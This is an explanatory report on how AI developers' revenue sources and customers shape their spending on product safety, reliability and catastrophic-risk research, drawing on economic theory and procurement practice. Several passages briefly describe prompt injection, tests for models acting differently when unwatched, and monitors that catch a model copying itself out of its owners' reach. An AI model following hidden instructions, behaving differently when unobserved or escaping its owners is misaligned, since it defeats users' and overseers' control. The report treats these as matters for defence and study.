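# How revenue models and customers shape what AI developers spend on safety

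## How AI developers earn money and what counts as safety spending

AI developers train large AI models and earn money from them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do little else. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also train models, most of them with support from older and larger businesses. All of these companies face demands to spend money on safety, which includes work as different as keeping violent images away from children and testing whether a model could help someone make a virus.

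Customers want some safety work and pay for it through the price of the product, but they have much less reason to pay for the rest. A company's revenue model (how it earns money) therefore plausibly affects which safety work it does and how much.

Customer revenue only partly determines what AI developers can spend, because investors also fund them. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Revenue covered a little under half of its adjusted costs, and the rest came from money it had raised. Anthropic's revenue covered about 97% of its costs in the same quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's share-offering documents that it had revenue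 of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Investors are counting on future customers, so demand affects the budget at both companies, but at OpenAI more of that effect comes through shareholders' expectations.

### Four revenue models

With a consumer subscription, a person pays a fixed monthly fee for a better version of a chatbot that most people use free. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that its products reach more than one billion people a week, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's third quarter, puts its paying users at over 100 million, or roughly one user in ten. If consumers supply about half of the quarter's $10 billion in revenue, each paying user contributes about $17 a month. Subscribers stay because the product is useful and familiar, and may hold months of their conversations. They can also cancel quickly,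 without anyone's approval, when a rival's chatbot is better or their own becomes tiresome. Heavy users pay the same fee as light users but cost the developer more in computing power, though they are probably less likely to cancel.

When a developer sells advertising, its customers are the companies that pay to show ads to users, who pay nothing. Advertisers stay while the audience is large and the ads produce sales, but they leave if their ads appear beside something embarrassing. Chatbot advertising is new and growing. The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's advertising run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $1 billion as of August 2026. That was about 2.5% of the company's total run rate.

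Businesses pay AI developers in two main ways. They can buy seats, at a fixed fee for each employee who uses the product, or they can pay for usage. Usage is mostly through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model, and the developer charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes. A law firm might buy 200 seats for its lawyers. A software company that builds a model into its own product would use the API, and its bill would rise as it gained customers.

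Enterprise customers, meaning the companies and public bodies that buy AI in these ways, are far fewer than subscribers, but each brings in far more revenue. Rijo reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, and that about 250 of them each brought in more than $10 million. Losing one of those 250 would cost Anthropic as much revenue as losing about 50,000 subscribers who pay $17 a month.

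Business customers tend to stay with a supplier partly because their staff have already checked it, connected its model to internal systems and rewritten procedures around it. Their formal commitment can be weaker. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", since a customer that pays by usage can use less. So far, though, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier.

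Cost is the obvious reason for corporate customers to stop buying AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) says corporate America is entering a phase of "sticker shock", and cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies from which the consultancy Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate worry about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Developers have to persuade these cost-conscious buyers to accept any safeguard that makes a model slower or more expensive to run.

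When an AI developer sells through a cloud platform, another company stands between it and the buyer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, and each also offers a catalogue of AI models that customers can use and pay for through their existing cloud bill. Claude is available through all three, as Sacra notes, and through Anthropic's own API. Buyers often choose this route because they have already approved the cloud company as a supplier and agreed terms with it. They stay for the same reason, but they may be more loyal to the cloud platform than to the model, and the same catalogue offers competing models.

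Sales through cloud platforms also make developers' revenues harder to compare. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud platform and the platform keeps $20. One developer can record revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while another records revenue of $80. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) calls this the biggest difference between the two companies' headline figures. Some of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore comes from an accounting choice, which alone would make the same safety budget look like a smaller share of revenue at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

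### The revenue mix at seven developers

OpenAI's commercial business began with consumers but has been shifting quickly toward business customers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August 2026 that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*, which relied on a person at the meeting. She said the company "entered the year at 60-40" and had expected the two to be equal only by the end of 2026. In a November interview, she said the split was half and half and that business revenue had doubled in a single quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). She credited coding tools, cybersecurity products and Dots, an assistant for companies.

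These statements are roughly consistent. If business revenue doubled to about $5 billion in the third quarter, it was about $2.5 billion in the second, or 37% of that quarter's $6.7 billion total. That is close to its 40% share at the start of the year. Consumer revenue would have risen from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion, so it was still growing while business revenue overtook it. However, every figure for the mix comes from one executive's remarks, and "half" is a round number.

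Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it has filed a prospectus, the document a company must give regulators and investors before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier. This came from metered usage and subscriptions, with no advertising. Revenue in 2023, the company's first year of commercial sales, was $41 million. Morningstar's analyst, who is outside the company, estimates that roughly 80% of revenue comes from businesses. Business revenue is not quite the same as metered usage, since a company can also buy subscriptions for its staff.

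It is harder to say how the four large technology companies earn money from AI. Google and Meta live mainly on advertising, and a better model can earn them money without being sold, by improving search results or the choice of ads people see. Microsoft and Amazon sell AI mostly as part of a cloud or software bill. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also resell other developers' models, and Microsoft has the right to keep reselling OpenAI's through 2032, according to Sacra. Google and Amazon also hold stakes in Anthropic, and in one quarter of 2026 Amazon booked more income from that investment than from its own advertising business, one of the largest in the world.

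| Developer | Main sources of revenue | Latest figures | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, business sales, some advertising | $10bn in Q3 2026, about half business and half consumer; advertising at $1bn a year in August | Total and split: company statements, through press reports (Dina, 东方财富网). Advertising: analyst estimate (Sacra) |
| Anthropic | Metered usage and subscriptions, partly through cloud platforms; no advertising | $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, $17.0bn in Q3; roughly 80% from businesses | Totals: company filing, unaudited (Rijo). Business share: analyst estimate (Morningstar) |
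| Google | Advertising first; also cloud (including resale of Claude) and subscriptions | AI revenue mixed into larger lines | Audited yearly accounts, by line of business |
| Meta | Almost entirely advertising | AI revenue mixed into advertising | Audited yearly accounts, by line of business |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud, including resale of OpenAI's models and Claude | AI revenue mixed into larger lines | Audited yearly accounts, by line of business |
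| Amazon | Retail, cloud (including resale of Claude), advertising | AI revenue mixed into larger lines | Audited yearly accounts, by line of business |
| xAI | Subscriptions to the Grok chatbot, API sales, advertising on the social network X | Split unclear | No dependable figure |

The best evidence on how revenue affects safety spending will probably come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn almost all their money from AI. A change in Google's safety budget could have many causes unrelated to who buys Gemini, its main AI model.

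### Three kinds of safety work

Product safety, which technology companies also call trust and safety, keeps a released product from harming or offending the people who use it. One example is a system that detects when a user seems to be considering suicide and changes the chatbot's reply. Another is software that estimates a user's age, so that a 14-year-old gets a stricter version than an adult. When harm occurs, it is usually to an identifiable user on a known date.

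Reliability and security work makes a model do what the customer asked and keeps attackers from hijacking its data and actions. A developer might measure how often its model invents a clause when summarising a contract, then train the model to do so less. It might also protect an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with software tools, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them instead of its owner's. This work counts as safety spending because developers often describe it as safety work and because some of its methods also apply to larger risks, though many engineers would call it quality control.

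Spending on security products that a developer sells should not count as safety spending. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Security, which searches a customer's code for weaknesses and proposes fixes. This may well make the world's software safer, but it does nothing to make Claude itself safer. If such spending counted, a developer would look more careful every time it launched a security product.

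Catastrophic-risk research is meant to prevent very large harms, such as the loss of human control over AI or an AI-assisted attack that kills many people. Before releasing a model, a developer can have biologists test whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The developer can also test whether the model behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is watching. This second kind of test is part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals and stay within the limits that people intend.

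Some companies have written rules that commit them to this kind of work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger precautions for more capable models. The company warned investors in its amended prospectus of November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means its models may soon speed up its own research enough to trigger extra safety rules. Those rules will cost money, and few if any customers seem to have asked for them.

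The categories overlap, and software that monitors agents is the hardest to classify. Such a program reads every action an agent is about to take and stops the agent when it strays outside its instructions. A bank wants the monitor to keep an agent from deleting the bank's records, which makes it reliability work. A researcher worried about loss of control wants the same monitor because it could catch a model trying to copy itself somewhere its owners cannot reach.

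The share of a safety budget that goes to catastrophic risk can depend heavily on how work is classified. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on research that is clearly about catastrophic risk, $200 million on other safety work and $40 million on agent monitors. Catastrophic-risk research is then 20% or 33% of the safety budget, depending on whether the monitors are included in it. A sensible rule is to classify work by the harm its team set out to prevent, and to note separately whether customers would have paid for it anyway. Companies have a strong incentive to use a broader rule when they describe their own spending.

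### Why company accounts have no safety line

Nobody outside these companies can look up what they spend on safety, because American companies usually group their costs by broad function and no accounting rule requires a line for safety. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, for example, divide $34 billion of costs into four lines, against revenue of $13.07 billion. Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, using leaked documents, which the *Financial Times* verified. The right-hand column below is an inference about where safety costs would normally fall.

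| Cost line | OpenAI, 2025 | Safety costs that probably sit inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18bn | Safety researchers' pay; computing power for experiments and for tests before release |
| Cost of revenue | $7.5bn | Filters and monitors that run whenever someone uses a model |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73bn | Staff who answer customers' questions about security |
| General and administrative | $1.57bn | Lawyers and policy staff |

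Safety work is thus spread across every expense line, and none of them shows it separately. It is especially hard to identify in research and development, because so much of that line is computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development in 2025, more than half of the line's total, and Zitron thinks most of this went on training models. The same bill may include safety compute, the computing power used for safety research, testing or monitoring. A chip costs the same whether it is training a new model or testing it for dangerous knowledge, and the supplier has no reason to invoice the two uses separately.

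Anthropic's filing reports $8.945 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That line groups costs by what the company bought rather than by purpose, so it doesn't show how much went to safety.

Developers also have reasons besides bookkeeping not to publish a safety figure. A company that published one would have to defend its definition, which critics could easily dispute, as the agent monitors show. If the figure later fell, rivals and journalists could use it to embarrass the company. Investors may also dislike a large figure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, argues that the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a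 normal business.

That reading is one commentator's judgement, but it fits the document's purpose, which is to sell shares. It fits less well with the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors can therefore spend on safety work that no customer has ordered, though they are not obliged to spend any particular amount.

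Outsiders therefore rely on proxies, and headcount is the easiest to get. Researchers can count the people whose job titles or professional profiles place them on a safety team and divide by total staff. But titles are vague, and one person may do several kinds of work. A bigger problem is that staff are not the main expense. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff and $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, or roughly $415,000 per employee over six months. Its computing bill for the same period was about $1.7 million per employee. Most of that computing presumably served customers and trained new models. Headcount doesn't show how much went to safety teams, so a company could hire many safety researchers, give them little computing power, and still appear to spend heavily on safety.

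Computing power is a more direct measure of a company's commitment to safety, since every team competes for chips. Outsiders almost never see how a company divides its chips, though, so they rely on its announcements, which can mislead. A promise of 20% of computing power could mean 20% of everything, 20% of what the research teams use, or 20% of what the company owned on the day of the promise. The last amount is fixed, so its share of the total falls as the company adds capacity. Anthropic's spending on computing quadrupled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If capacity grew at the same rate, a company could keep a promise of 20% of its original capacity while giving safety only 5% of its capacity a year later.

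The third proxy for safety spending is the number of safety papers a developer publishes. Anyone can count these papers and sort them by subject, so this is the only measure that separates catastrophic-risk research from other safety work without inside information. Alignment researchers publish because they come from an academic culture and want colleagues elsewhere to build on their work. People who tune self-harm filters or block new prompt injections mostly don't publish, partly because a detailed account would help attackers. Paper counts therefore tend to overstate the share of a company's safety budget that goes to catastrophic risk. They also give a two-person theory paper the same weight as a paper on an experiment that used a million dollars' worth of chips.

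## Why customers pay for some kinds of safety and not others

A developer that cares only about profit keeps spending on a kind of safety work until the last dollar spent brings back one dollar. The return can come from profit on sales won or kept, lawsuits and incidents avoided, or lower running costs. Software that stops a support chatbot from inventing refund policies might do all three.

Early dollars usually bring back more than later ones, because engineers fix the cheap and obvious problems first. Spending therefore stops where:

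m·R′(s) + L′(s) + C′(s) = 1

- **s** is the yearly spending on one kind of safety work, with computing power priced at what it could have earned elsewhere.
- **R(s)** is the yearly revenue that the developer wins or keeps because of that spending.
- **m** is the profit margin on that revenue, after the cost of serving the customers.
- **L(s)** is the expected legal and incident cost that the spending avoids, such as damages, fines and emergency repairs.
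- **C(s)** is the operating cost that the spending saves.
- The mark **′** means the change from one more dollar, so R′(s) is the revenue that the last dollar of spending brings in.

Someone deciding on behalf of society would add H(s), the expected harm to outsiders that the spending prevents and that the developer would never have paid for:

m·R′(s) + L′(s) + C′(s) + H′(s) = 1

With the extra term, the sum falls to one only at a higher level of spending. This is a simplification, because a customer taken from a rival adds to the developer's profit without making society richer, and customers may gain more from a safer product than they pay for it. But for very large harms, H is likely to matter far more than either of these effects.

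### An invented example

Suppose a developer has $5 billion of business contracts coming up for renewal. It could spend $10 million on a guardrail, which is a filter or rule around a model that blocks or changes unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. The guardrail would raise the renewal rate by 0.5 percentage points, adding $25 million in revenue, or $12.5 million in profit at a 50% margin. The developer buys it and comes out $2.5 million ahead.

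The same developer could spend $10 million on a research project that cuts the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That is worth $20 million to society, twice what it costs. But a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so the project is worth at most $5 million to the company's owners, and they turn it down. It is worth $5 million to them only if the catastrophe would wipe the company out. If the company would lose only a tenth of its value, the project is worth $500,000 to them.

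A profit-seeking company could still have reason to fund catastrophic-risk research. If the project in the example cut the risk by 1 in 10,000 instead, it would be worth up to $50 million to the owners, and they should gladly pay for it. But nobody can confidently tell these two probabilities apart. A manager can defend the guardrail with renewal figures and interviews with customers who left, but can only guess how much the research would reduce the risk.

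### Harm to people outside the sale

Harm to people who aren't customers costs a developer money only if victims sue, regulators fine the developer or customers leave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is sexual imagery made without the consent of the person shown. That person suffers the psychological and social harm, while the developer's customer is the user who made the image.

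Competition can make this worse because, as the same report points out, a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. R′ is then negative, and the benefits of the testing have to cover both its cost and the lost sales.

Some customers do bear part of the wider harm, though. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, compares customers by how much of the harm from AI accidents and misuse would fall on them. A company that runs critical infrastructure could face lawsuits and a ruined reputation if an AI system disrupted its service, so it has good reason to demand reliability. A consumer may worry about a chatbot exposing their personal data to thieves but care much less whether it makes cyberattacks easier in general. Governments are the customers most likely to treat catastrophic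 risks as risks to themselves.

Gertz and Kilcrease expect safety work that businesses demand to have "imperfect but nonetheless positive spillover benefits" for national security. They base this on dozens of confidential interviews and a good deal of reasoning about incentives, rather than on figures for what developers spend. They also note that developers use their own models internally, including to write the code for the next ones, and this use has no outside customer who could insist on safeguards.

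### Subscribers who are about to leave

Customers can also fail to get safety work that would benefit them. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist chooses the quality of its product to suit the marginal buyer, the one who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. When the company improves its product, it can raise the price only by what this buyer would pay for the improvement. A larger rise would drive this buyer away, even if everyone else would have paid it.

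Suppose ten people each pay $17 a month for a chatbot. Nine of them would pay another $1 a month for stronger protection of their stored conversations, but the tenth, who is close to cancelling, would pay only 10 cents more. The developer can raise the price by 10 cents and collect an extra $1 a month, or raise it by $1 and gain $9 but lose the tenth subscriber's $17. If protecting all ten costs $3 a month, the developer leaves the protection out, even though it is worth $9.10 a month to them.

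Spence's result also implies that a company provides too much of a quality when the marginal buyer values it more than the average buyer does. A developer's safeguards therefore depend partly on which customers are deciding whether to subscribe or cancel. If they are adults tired of a chatbot that refuses harmless requests, the developer will tend to make its safeguards weaker than its average subscriber would like. Protections for children become a selling point when those customers are parents considering a family account.

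A user with months of stored conversations loses something by switching to a rival chatbot. This gives each developer a little of the monopoly power that Spence wrote about, though none of them is a monopolist.

### What business customers can measure

Companies that buy through an API can compare models on price, speed, coding tests and the share of known prompt injections each resists, then send more of their work to whichever does best. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how rewards of this kind can damage work that nobody measures.

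In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of the results. Attending to one task makes it harder to attend to the others, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest. Critics of performance pay for teachers feared that tying pay to pupils' test scores in basic skills could lead teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

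Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for work that is essential but unmeasured. A homeowner can see whether a builder finishes on time but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed.

API customers reward developers for speed and accuracy, but they have no measure of whether a model would pursue goals of its own once it became more capable. Thousands of separate customers can't agree to stop rewarding speed and pay a fixed fee instead. Within the company, however, managers can pay alignment researchers a salary that doesn't depend on product targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put tasks that are hard to measure into separate jobs from those that are easy to measure,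 which is a decent argument for a separate safety team with a protected budget.

In the same model, though, rewarding measured work can also encourage unmeasured work if doing the first makes the second easier. Agent monitors are a likely example, since both banks and loss-of-control researchers want them.

Developers may underinvest even in safety that business customers want and can measure. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the developer's does not.

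The order of decisions matters because the developer chooses how much safety training to do before it negotiates fees. The agencies can then add their own training before they compete for travellers. A safer model is worth more to an agency, so the developer can charge more for it, but the agency keeps part of the gain in the negotiation. If each dollar of avoided accident losses raises the developer's fees by 50 cents, the developer will stop training when another dollar of spending would prevent less than $2 of losses.

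Tsoy finds that the developer may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the competing agencies generally invest more than that. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment, though strict ones reduce profits and could drive the developer out of the market. These results come from theory rather than data, and the model leaves out catastrophic risks. The developer's shortfall would probably be larger for those risks, because neither the developer nor the agencies would bear most of the harm, so the agencies would have little reason to pay for prevention.

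### Safety that buyers cannot check

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can inspect clothes before paying but judges a wine by drinking it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, call these search goods and experience goods. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. For example, a driver may never learn whether the part a mechanic replaced was faulty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry after paying the bill.

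Customers can judge some qualities of an AI model before they buy it, others only after using it, and some not at all. A law firm can try out the model's drafting before it buys 200 seats, and after a few months its lawyers will know how often the model invents a clause. But they cannot tell whether the model would behave differently if it detected that it was unmonitored. A developer that has spent years studying this problem can make the same promise in a sales meeting as one that has ignored it, so the firm has little reason to pay more for the careful developer's model.

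Independent tests could let buyers check developers' safety promises, but according to Gertz and Kilcrease, they don't currently help ordinary buyers much. Developers publish model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but the cards have no common format and are mostly for technical readers. Outside evaluators also write mainly for researchers. A cautious company may therefore buy a riskier model than it meant to, or buy nothing.

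Better tests would solve only part of the problem. Even a law firm with a perfect estimate of a model's catastrophic risk would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, so it might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

### Users and advertisers

A chatbot funded by advertising has to attract both users and advertisers. Rochet and Tirole study businesses of this type, which they call platforms, in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2002 working paper, published in 2003). A platform often makes its money on one side and treats the other as a loss leader. For example, newspapers and free television offer cheap or free content to an audience and make their profit from advertisers.

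In their basic model, a monopoly platform earns:

profit = (p₁ + p₂ − c) × D₁(p₁) × D₂(p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices that the two sides pay for each interaction, and c is what the interaction costs the platform. D₁ and D₂ are the shares of each side willing to take part at those prices. Because the model multiplies D₁ by D₂, losing 1% of either side reduces interactions by 1%. The platform therefore shifts charges from one side to the other until raising either price by the same small amount would lose the same share of interactions.

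A safeguard can affect revenue the way a price cut does, by reducing revenue per user while keeping more users. Suppose a developer stops showing ads in conversations about illness and loses 3% of its ad revenue per user. If 1% more users stay as a result, total ad revenue falls by about 2%. If 5% more stay, it rises by about 2%. The developer considers users' feelings about the ads only as far as they affect the size of the audience it can sell to advertisers. It considers advertisers' feelings directly because advertisers pay. A person whom a user defames with the chatbot's help is neither a user nor an advertiser in this exchange, so the harm affects revenue only if users or advertisers object.

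Advertisers also gain influence when people use several chatbots. Rochet and Tirole show that if people on one side of a market use several platforms, the platforms compete harder on price for the other side. An advertiser who dislikes one chatbot's safeguards, or its lack of them, can reach many of the same people through another.

The basic model fits payment cards better than media, because readers usually come for the articles and not to meet advertisers. Weyl's *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* allows for more differences between users and finds a version of Spence's result: a profit-seeking platform considers only the effects on its marginal users. Loyal users who hate the medical ads but would never leave have no influence on the decision. Tan and Wright (2018) later showed that Weyl had misstated the formulas comparing the most profitable prices with the best ones for society.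 Once corrected, his results explain the incentive to change a price slightly, not the total distortion. They can suggest which way advertising pushes a developer's next decision about safeguards, but not how far its safeguards are from what society would choose.

### Harm larger than the company

In the invented example, the developer valued the research at a quarter of its worth to society because the possible harm was four times the company's value. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analysed this situation for accidents in general. A person or company is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full damages a court might award. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. A power company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because most of the possible loss would fall on other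 people.

Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident and ℓ the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·ℓ. A company that is indifferent to risk, with assets y smaller than ℓ, minimises x + p(x)·y. It spends too little on care, and if y is small enough it spends nothing.

This result assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that this gives it a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the catastrophe in the example has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, and courts would treat the $10 million research project as part of proper care. A developer that skips the project faces an expected liability of $50 million, which is 1 in 10,000 of its $500 billion value. Doing the research removes that liability, so the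 developer funds a project it would reject under strict liability. But courts would have to decide what proper care means for a new technology, and they may well require less than this project.

It is uncertain how soon a real developer would run out of money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers damages of about $20 billion, which insurers could feasibly cover. That is two quarters of OpenAI's recent revenue. A company valued at $500 billion could perhaps raise that much by selling shares, but much of its value would rest on investors' hopes of future profit, which might collapse after the disaster that led to the claim.

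One remedy is compulsory insurance, which would make the developer pay in advance for harm beyond its own means. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the customer is, and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer could check whether a factory has sprinklers much more easily than it could judge the quality of an alignment team's research. Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies because they struggle to estimate the risks.

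Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a party that has more assets and some control over the injurer. If a court could hold Amazon, Google or Microsoft partly liable for harm done by a model it resold through its cloud platform, the company would have more to lose than a smaller developer and could refuse to offer the model until the developer had tested it properly.

### Owners who want more than profit

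All of this assumes that owners want only profit, which is doubtful for some AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and Gertz and Kilcrease write that this at first gave them some protection from market pressure. Google and Meta could pay for AI out of their other businesses.

The formula can allow for such owners. Let w be the weight they give to a dollar of harm to outsiders, where 0 means that they ignore it and 1 means that they treat it as their own loss:

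m·R′(s) + L′(s) + C′(s) + w·H′(s) = 1

The $10 million research project was worth $5 million to the company and another $15 million to everyone else. Suppose the owners value a dollar of benefit to others at w times a dollar of their own. They will fund the project if 5 + 15w is at least 10, so w only has to be one third or more.

Revenue lets owners like these spend more on safety, but it doesn't determine what they spend it on. A developer can use profit from coding tools to fund research on loss of control, even if no programmer asked for it. Competition still limits how much of this research it can do, because a rival that skips it can charge less or release sooner. The owners may also decide that they must stay ahead commercially to have any influence on how AI develops. Even if they sincerely believe this, it leads to many of the same decisions as profit-seeking.

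The two motives should lead to different spending when the customers change. A profit-seeking developer that moves from consumers to businesses should shift its safety budget toward reliability and security, but its spending on catastrophic-risk research should change little. If a developer's owners give real weight to outsiders, that research should grow with total revenue, whoever the customers are, and shrink when money is short. Even a published safety budget from OpenAI might not separate the two explanations, because its total revenue and the share that comes from businesses have risen together.

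## Business procurement and the safeguards it requires

Business customers use procurement, the process of checking, choosing and contracting with a supplier, to press AI developers for work on reliability and security. Banks and hospitals tend to be strict, because a supplier's mistake can expose account details or harm a patient.

A hospital group might want an agent to draft discharge letters. The agent would read patients' records, test results and referral letters, and file each draft for a doctor to approve. The hospital plans to buy directly from the developer rather than through a cloud platform, which large companies have become much more willing to do. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives in which about 80% were comfortable using models hosted by the developer, up from about 40% in March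 2024. A developer that sells directly has to pass the hospital's checks itself.

### The questionnaire and the certificates

The hospital's security team first sends the developer a questionnaire. Many questions are ones that any software supplier would get, such as how it encrypts data, which of its staff can read the data, and how soon it would report a break-in. Others are new. Torossian (2026), in *What Procurement Asks AI Vendors Now*, lists several that buyers had started asking in the previous 18 months: where the supplier stores data, where its training data came from, how often the model makes things up, and whether it is biased. Torossian writes for a public relations trade site, and the list is a practitioner's impression rather than a count.

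The developer needs compliance staff to answer these questions and engineers to measure the error rates. Most of this is reliability and security work, though testing for bias is closer to product safety. Staff can reuse most of the answers for the next hospital, so the cost per customer falls as the developer gains customers.

The hospital also asks for certificates so that it doesn't have to check everything itself. The most familiar is SOC 2, though it is strictly a report. An independent accountant examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report must cover security, and the supplier chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which is roughly whether the system processes data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date.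 A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that the supplier closed their accounts on time.

An auditor can complete a SOC 2 audit without ever prompting the model. A developer could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even if its model invents drug doses or follows an instruction hidden in a scanned referral letter.

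ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard specifically for AI. To be certified, a developer must have an AI policy, name the people responsible for it, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on individuals and society, and keep records of how it addressed them. According to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, a guide to a newer standard, this kind of audit covers policies and management well but can't show a buyer whether an agent behaves safely under attack.

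ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk than SOC 2 does. A developer assessing its model's effects on society, as the standard requires, could reasonably include the chance that someone uses the model to make a pathogen. But the developer decides how much risk to accept, and a hospital buying the model can't learn from the certificate how much that was. To get either certificate, developers mainly spend money on compliance staff, access controls and record-keeping.

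### Data terms, test evidence and logs

The hospital's lawyers then negotiate what the developer may do with patients' data. American health-privacy law requires the hospital to sign a contract with any supplier that handles patient records, and this contract applies the law's requirements to the developer. The hospital will want the contract to forbid training on the records, limit who can see them and set a date for deleting them.

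Contract clauses can decide a sale. Data-retention terms can matter more than benchmark scores, according to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026). When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz listed data-retention issues with its Fable model among the likely reasons.

To meet such terms, the developer needs engineers who can make deletion work across backups and data centres in several countries. This security work can make other safety work harder, because a developer that keeps no conversations will struggle to notice a user who is planning an attack through a long series of innocent-looking questions.

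Next, the hospital wants evidence that the agent works. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies increasingly used public benchmarks as a first filter and then ran their own trials. Probably no public benchmark measures how often an agent leaves an allergy out of a discharge letter. The developer therefore needs test engineers and enough computing power to rerun thousands of cases for each new version.

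OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, which makes software that attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. It planned to build the software into Frontier, its platform for business agents, so that customers could test agents for prompt injection, data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour outside company policy, and keep records of the results. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push to help corporate customers reduce their risks.

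OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid for Promptfoo. Investors had valued the company at $119 million the year before, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). If OpenAI paid about that much, the price was around 0.6% of its 2025 research and development spending. The deal is still unusually direct evidence that business demand affects safety spending, because OpenAI justified it by citing what enterprises need. One drawback is that a hospital comparing OpenAI with its rivals might now use a testing tool that OpenAI owns. OpenAI has promised to keep developing the open-source version, so outsiders can at least inspect that code.

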